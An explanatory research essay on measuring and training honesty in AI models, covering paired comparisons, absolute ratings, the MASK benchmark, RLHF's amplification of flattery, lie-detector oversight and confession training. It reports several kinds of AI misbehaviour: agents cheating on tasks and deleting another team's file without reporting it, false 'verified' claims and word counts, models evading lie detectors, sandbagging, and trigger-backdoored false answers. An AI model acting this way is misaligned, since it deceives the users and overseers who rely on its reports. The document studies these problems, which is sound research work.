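A tie option gives an evaluator part of the freedom a witness has to reject everyone in a line-up. At a 5% base rate, a perfect judge who calls a tie whenever two responses are equally honest would flag 38 of the 40 dishonest responses and no honest ones, missing only the two that were paired with each other. At 50%, the judge would miss 200 of 400, twice as many as without the tie option, because they would call a tie on every pair of dishonest responses instead of flagging one of the two.

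A tie is ambiguous because it can mean that both responses are honest or that both are dishonest. Replacing it with those two options solves this in principle, since a perfect judge would then label every response correctly. The evaluator also keeps the benefit of reading the responses side by side.

These answers are absolute judgments, though, so they bring back the criterion that forced choice had removed. An evaluator with a strong truth bias could answer "both are honest" to most pairs, while one with a low threshold for suspicion could answer "both are dishonest" to most.

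### Anchors and the origin of the scale

A developer can also fix the zero point by adding an anchor, a response whose honesty people have already settled. If the anchor sits exactly on the boundary between honest and dishonest, its score can be set to 0, and the score of any other response follows from how often it beats the anchor:

v = ln(share of wins / share of losses)

A response that wins 6 of 20 comparisons with the anchor scores ln(0.3 / 0.7), or −0.85, which puts it on the dishonest side. But with only 20 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to 0.1, so the response could still be honest, and borderline cases like this one need many more comparisons.

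Choosing the anchor is harder than doing the arithmetic. Response B, which plainly admits that the file is missing, would be a poor boundary because a report could be a little less candid than B and still be honest. A better anchor might be a report that mentions the missing file only in its last line, if people can agree that this is barely honest enough. The anchor would also need to come from a similar task, or the evaluator may end up comparing how difficult the two tasks were.

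One anchor sets the zero of a scale but not the size of its unit. Franceschini and Maisano, who work on quality engineering, set both by adding two anchor objects to their rankings. For honesty, these could be a report at the boundary between honest and dishonest and one that everybody considers flagrantly dishonest. A score halfway between them would then mean the same thing from one batch to the next.

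Other methods look for the origin without an anchor, by asking a different kind of question. Suppose people choose between one gift, A, and a bundle of two gifts, B and C, and that the value of a bundle is the sum of its parts. If someone adds c to the value of every gift, the difference becomes

(v_B + c) + (v_C + c) − (v_A + c) = v_B + v_C − v_A + c

The constant no longer cancels, so the choices contain information about where zero is, which here means receiving nothing. Shuford, Jones and Bock used choices between lotteries for the same purpose in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*. They estimated the value of four birthday gifts relative to no gift, and the results matched those of an earlier experiment with single gifts and pairs of gifts.

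Böckenholt's 2004 paper presents three methods for locating the origin within a single statistical framework. It tests whether the data support a particular origin by comparing nested models, where one model is a restricted version of another. Ordinary paired comparisons fit every origin equally well, so the test needs additional information. Orme's more direct solution is to add calibration questions to the survey.

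For honesty, the equivalent of "no gift" would be a passage that misleads nobody. An evaluator could compare a report with a copy that contains one extra sentence. If evaluators split evenly over which version is more honest across many trials, the sentence probably adds no dishonesty. But faults in a report may not add up as gifts do. Two sentences that hide the same missing file are hardly twice as misleading as one, and an omission can't be tested by removing a sentence.

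### How benchmarks decide what counts as dishonest

All of these repairs require an absolute judgment, and people and AI judges disagree about those as well. To deal with this, honesty benchmarks count a response as dishonest only if it fails a defined test.

MASK, a benchmark that Richard Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares what a model asserts with what it appears to believe. The researchers first ask the model about a fact several times in neutral conditions to check whether it has a stable belief. They then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. If its statement contradicts its earlier answers, the response counts as a lie. A model that sincerely repeats a false belief counts as honest but inaccurate. The comparison therefore separates dishonesty from error without access to the model's reasoning. However, MASK is designed to detect false statements,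 so it could miss a report that hides a missing file using only true sentences.

Asad and colleagues used 334 MASK items but labelled the responses differently. Their AI judge, GPT-5-Nano, reads the question, the true statement, the model's written reasoning and its answer. To call a response deceptive, the judge must identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form, and what evidence suggests this was deliberate. It must first rule out ten innocent explanations, such as an ordinary error or a deceptive plan that the model considered and dropped. It labels the response "none" when the evidence is unclear. This standard is narrower than dishonesty as defined here, which does not require proof of intent.

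Even with such detailed instructions, AI judges applied the definition differently. Asad and colleagues gave the same prompt to three more judges and had all four label 600 responses, half of which GPT-5-Nano had classified as deceptive.

| Judges | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.8% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-Nano and Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.2% | 0.60 |
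| GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5% | 0.39 |

Much of the disagreement was about how readily to call a response deceptive. The published agreement figures imply that GPT-5-Nano called about 300 of the responses deceptive, Claude Sonnet 5 about 280, GPT-5.6 Luna about 270 and Gemini 3.8 Flash only about 150. A developer who switched from GPT-5-Nano to Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge would see the measured rate of deception halve, even if the responses stayed the same.

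GPT-5-Nano's labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators. It flagged 89% of the responses that most annotators called deceptive and 11% of those they called non-deceptive. These figures exclude responses the annotators found unclear. About two-thirds of the responses in the sample were deceptive, and 94% of the model's flags matched the human label. If only 5% of responses were deceptive, its flags would be right only 29% of the time.

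Asad and colleagues also asked the suspect model to estimate the probability that its own answer was true. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this rating has a natural midpoint, since a rating below 50% means the model reports that its answer is probably false. For two models that had not been asked to lie, low ratings separated deceptive from non-deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88. The method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a harmless trigger appeared, such as a female name. Two of these models rated their false answers as about 85% likely to be true. It is hard to tell whether such a model is lying or mistaken, and the rating alone is not enough to decide.

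### Rates need absolute labels

A ranking of models shows which ones misbehave less, but a company deciding whether to use a model also wants to know how often it misbehaves. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Rates of 60%, 70% and 80% would produce the same ranking but lead to very different practical advice.

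Cheating is not the same as dishonesty, since an agent can take a forbidden shortcut and admit it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case that may involve both. An agent assigned to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. To count such a run as cheating, someone has to decide that the agent did something forbidden, which is an absolute judgment about one run.

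Errors in those judgments can badly distort a low rate. If a judge catches 80% of dishonest responses and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the rate it measures is

measured rate = 0.80 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

With true rates of 1.8% and 0.1%, as in Zhang's two collections, this judge would report 6.35% and 5.08%. False alarms would almost entirely hide the eighteenfold difference. Someone who knew the judge's error rates could calculate the 1.8% from the 6.35%. But if they believed the false-alarm rate was 5% when it was actually 6%, a reading of 6.35% would correspond to only about 0.5%, and their estimate of 1.8% would be more than three times the true rate.

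Zhang's team therefore concentrated on avoiding false alarms in severe cases. Under its instructions, which *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* prints in full, the judge decides whether a reasonable user would be misled when the agent had access to accurate information. The judge answers yes or no, and separately marks the case a "tough call" if it would expect to give each answer about half the time. In one such case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page. The link probably worked, since the agent had written it and deployed it successfully, but the agent had not verified it. While refining these instructions, the team had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the strongest case for innocence before deciding whether each severe label should stand.

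## What happens when comparisons or scores become the training signal?

A model trained on evaluators' judgments learns to produce whatever those judgments reward, including responses that evaluators wrongly prefer. An evaluator's slight preference for confident reports causes a few extra errors in a test, but in training it can make confident reports much more common, whether or not they are true. This can happen with both comparisons and scores. Most of the experiments measured response quality, agreement with users or correctness, but two recent studies trained models on pairs of truthful and deceptive responses.

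### From judgments to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with evaluators' choices between two responses to the same request. Developers then train a reward model, which is a language model that gives each response a number, r. They adjust it to minimise a loss that grows when its numbers disagree with the evaluators' choices:

loss = −ln P(chosen response wins)

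P is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the two values of r, which serve as the scores. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point below.

In the last step, the main model writes new responses and the developers adjust it to earn higher rewards. They usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

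objective = average reward − β × KL

KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the model's response probabilities have changed, and β sets the size of the penalty.

A reward model can also learn from scores. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) rescaled 1–7 ratings to 0–1, then trained a reward model to predict them by minimizing squared error.

### How a small error becomes a target

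Suppose evaluators read the two reports on the missing file without opening the table of tax rates, and choose the false response A over the candid response B 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this will score A higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the agent could write only A or B, the best policy under the objective above would multiply the odds of A by e^(0.20/β). An agent that wrote A 20% of the time before training would write it 65% of the time with β at 0.1, and 93% of the time with β at 0.05.

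Random mistakes would not create this target, because over many comparisons they would favour A and B equally often. Scores can create the same target if A's average rating is slightly higher than B's.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version for flattery. To a first approximation, training makes a model more agreeable if, among the responses it already tends to write, those that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than the others. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop the increase. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that evaluators' working conditions may be another source of shared bias.

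### Ratings and choices often disagree

The two formats can also give a reward model different training signals for the same responses. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and online workers judge answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B, for accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Evaluators either scored single answers from 1 to 7 or picked the better of two, with ties allowed. The researchers then checked whether the scores and choices agreed on each pair.

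| Result for each pair | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Ratings and paired comparisons disagreed on almost 60% of pairs, but in most of those cases only one format produced a tie. Different workers did the rating and the comparing, so some of the human disagreement would have arisen even with a single format. When a fourth worker compared the same pairs as three others, they matched the group's verdict only 62.7% of the time, counting it as half a match when only one side called a tie.

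Bansal and colleagues also collected scores from evaluators who could see both answers. These scores disagreed with the scores given to each answer on its own for 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as the choices did. Seeing a second answer may therefore change a judgment as much as having to choose does, although ordinary inconsistency could explain part of both disagreement rates.

It is unclear which format draws more attention to accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, people gave higher ratings to denser answers but preferred accurate ones when comparing answers. But in one of the paper's detailed examples, people who compared answers chose the denser one, while raters marked it down for density and for not following the instructions.

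The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and had people judge the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, Alpaca-7B's win rate rose from 33.9% without a reward model to 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When people rated answers, the win rate rose by about 5 percentage points with the model trained on ratings and 4 with the one trained on choices. Training on choices therefore had a clear advantage only when people also evaluated the results by choosing.

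### Do comparisons reward flattery?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for flattery in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which online workers picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 described how the responses in 15,000 pairs differed on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted from these features which response the worker had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of being chosen. But truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

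The researchers also tested a reward model trained on both human and AI judgments, which Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they wrote a short correction and had a language model write a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the flattering answer higher than the short correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

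Two kinds of flattery increased while Claude 2 was trained with this reward model, but Claude 2 already flattered users before that stage. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several responses, two kinds of flattery decreased. They decreased further when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model read. The request changed the criterion but not the format, which suggests that the criterion can matter even when evaluators always compare responses.

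Newer work finds that the preference for flattery is weaker and less general than the early results suggested. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons and separated appropriate agreement from agreement with claims that needed correcting.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
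|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People often preferred agreeable responses when the user was right, and rewarding those is not a mistake. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the more agreeable response to invalid claims about morals or relationships won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study diverse values, it lost slightly more often than it won. All three datasets contain comparisons, so the difference must come from the people, the examples or the instructions. The researchers did not train models on the data, so they did not measure how much flattery each dataset would produce.

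Some apparent increases in flattery after training may also be measurement errors. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) studied 13 model versions from before and after this kind of training. Researchers often measure flattery by counting how many answers a model changes when a user disagrees. That count can rise because the model holds its original answers less firmly, even if the user's opinion has no more influence than before.

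### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder for people to spot. They trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using rewards based either on comparisons from Chatbot Arena or on people's evaluations of answers with supporting arguments. They trained another model to write programs and rewarded it when the programs passed two simple tests. People then judged each output alone, with 3 minutes for an answer and 10 for a program.

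| Training signal | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Evaluations of answers with arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first two rows show almost the same harm from comparisons and single judgments, but these figures are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the disputed figures cannot show how strong that incentive is, or whether it differs between comparisons and single judgments.

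### Adding a lie detector to the comparisons

A lie detector may help evaluators identify deceptive responses that they cannot recognise themselves. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained one on a model's internal activations and used it to label comparisons. Their dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI about rumours of a problem with an app's recommendations. According to the background facts, the app had recommended unsuitable content to children, but in the deceptive answer, the AI denies that anything unusual happened.

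The detector judges each response separately, so its flags are absolute labels. A program then gives a truthful response 1 point, a flagged deceptive response −1 and an unflagged deceptive response 2. These values imitate two evaluators, a cheap one who prefers lies that go unnoticed and an expensive one who reviews flagged responses and usually prefers the truth. The program uses the Bradley-Terry formula to choose between responses based on their points. An unflagged lie beats the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie beats it 12% of the time, not the 5% that Cundy and Gleave give. The model then trains on these choices in the usual way, without further use of the detector.

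With a detector that catches 70% of lies, the lie would win only 30% of comparisons, yet models that learned by trying out their own responses still gave deceptive answers to most questions. Unflagged lies earned the highest reward, and a model that tries many responses can learn to produce more of them. Models that learned directly from the fixed pairs had less opportunity to learn this, and fewer than 25% of their answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates. Both methods produced mostly honest models when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies. A stronger penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also helped at lower detection rates.

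*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with much larger models. At a 99% detection rate, the share of deceptive answers that the detector missed after training fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Larger models were already more honest before the final stage of training, which helps explain the trend. Even 14% is high for everyday use, but the simulated cheap evaluator always preferred unflagged lies, and real evaluators may not.

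### When the detector flags honest responses

A high detection rate is less useful if the detector also flags many truthful responses. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained and used the detector on the same kind of data, it flagged under 3% of truthful responses at a 90% detection rate for all but the smallest models. When they trained it on MASK, the benchmark of false statements made under pressure, and used it on DolusChat, it flagged more than 30% of truthful responses for the Qwen family of models. A detector trained on answers written by other models also performed poorly on the model's own writing. For one model with 8 billion parameters, it flagged more than half of truthful responses at high detection rates.

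In the standard method, these false alarms mostly waste the expensive evaluator's time. A variant called SOLiD-Defer removes that evaluator and gives every flagged response −1, including truthful ones. When the detection rate was at least 90%, it produced about as little undetected deception as the standard method, even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged about half of truthful responses.

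The pairing helps explain why so many false alarms did little harm. If the detector catches 99% of lies and independently flags half of truthful responses, the truthful response still wins about 69% of comparisons, down from 87% with the expensive evaluator. When the detector flags both responses, each wins half the time, so those pairs give the reward model no information about honesty but don't favour the lie.

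However, every pair in these experiments contained one truthful and one deceptive response. In ordinary data, most pairs might contain two honest responses, and penalising whichever one the detector wrongly flagged could teach the model to avoid harmless topics or wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that the pairing is unrealistic. They also studied only deception that the conversation can expose. The detector also needs access to the model's activations.

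### Rewards from lists of criteria

Developers can also reward single responses for meeting a list of criteria, usually called a rubric. Judges may be less swayed by tone this way than in side-by-side comparisons, but a rubric can reward flattery by mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided awkward corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

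The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause this problem. For each, they trained a small Llama model with a rubric that rewarded the value and another copy with one that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap was small but grew throughout training, and the first group had the higher rate for all 20 values. With 20 randomly chosen values, rewarding the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so rubrics do not encourage flattery in general.

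The training method also turned the scores back into comparisons. For each request, the model wrote several responses, and the program calculated how far each score was above or below the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 2 give the same advantages as scores of 6, 6, 6 and 7. If every response is dishonest, the least dishonest still gets a positive advantage. The advantages therefore have no fixed zero point for honesty, just as in paired comparison, even though the judge gave absolute scores.

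Some rubrics are designed for comparing responses. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a judge uses the criteria to compare two responses in both orders, and the system records a preference only if the verdicts match. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics that help a judge predict which of two responses people preferred.

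Even a reward that a program can check may favour dishonesty if the reward for bluffing is too high. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and then receives a reward of r, while a bluff always receives b, honesty yields more reward on average only when r/b is greater than 1/p. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that models stopped being honest near this threshold. In one condition, where p was 0.86 and the predicted threshold was 1.16, honesty collapsed at a ratio of 0.60 but persisted at 1.10 and 1.60.

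### Rewarding a separate honesty report

An overall reward can favor a good-looking answer over an honest one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After answering a request, the model writes a second report, called a confession, that lists what the answer should have done, explains whether it did so, and mentions any uncertainties. A reward model scores only the confession's accuracy and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model can report that it broke a rule without reducing that reward.

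In its confession, the coding agent would ideally list "use the rates in the named file" as a requirement and report that it had not met it. Response A could still mislead a user who did not see the confession.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure seems to be a share of all cases, not just those where the model broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

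*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might be honest even when it could fool the judge. If a false confession convinces the judge 50% of the time and an honest one does so more often, the model gets more reward on average by being honest. Honest confessions should also be easier to check, because they show the judge where to look.

One test used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put false word counts after them. The judge became worse at spotting these failures during training, but the model's confessions, which the same judge scored, became almost 100% accurate.

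Barak and colleagues later found that training made admissions more common in most tests but apparently less common in one for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. Barak and colleagues also warn that a confession may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about, a weakness it shares with any fixed list of criteria.

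Confession training changes the same model that writes the main answers, so it could affect those answers too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in extra weights that stay off while the main model writes its answers.

### Has any study isolated the format?

None of these studies shows whether comparisons or scores train more honest models when everything else is equal. Confessions have their own criterion, judge and second text to evaluate, so their results cannot be attributed to absolute rating. The lie-detector experiments combine absolute flags with comparisons and don't test a version that trains on the flags alone.

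Bansal and colleagues compared the two formats more directly, by having GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same responses by the same criteria in both. But they trained on about 46,500 choices and 24,600 ratings, used a different loss for each, and discarded tied choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) matched the data more carefully by collecting choices for responses that already had ratings. Its best reward model combined the two approaches and scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a test of response quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models trained to classify responses generally did better than Bradley-Terry ones on two datasets, which suggests that the loss can matter as well as the feedback format.

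A direct test for honesty would have the same evaluators both rate and compare the same reports. They would judge only honesty, spend equal time on each method, and have the same access to the agent's log for both. Researchers would then train one copy of the model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, and check each copy's new reports against what it did.
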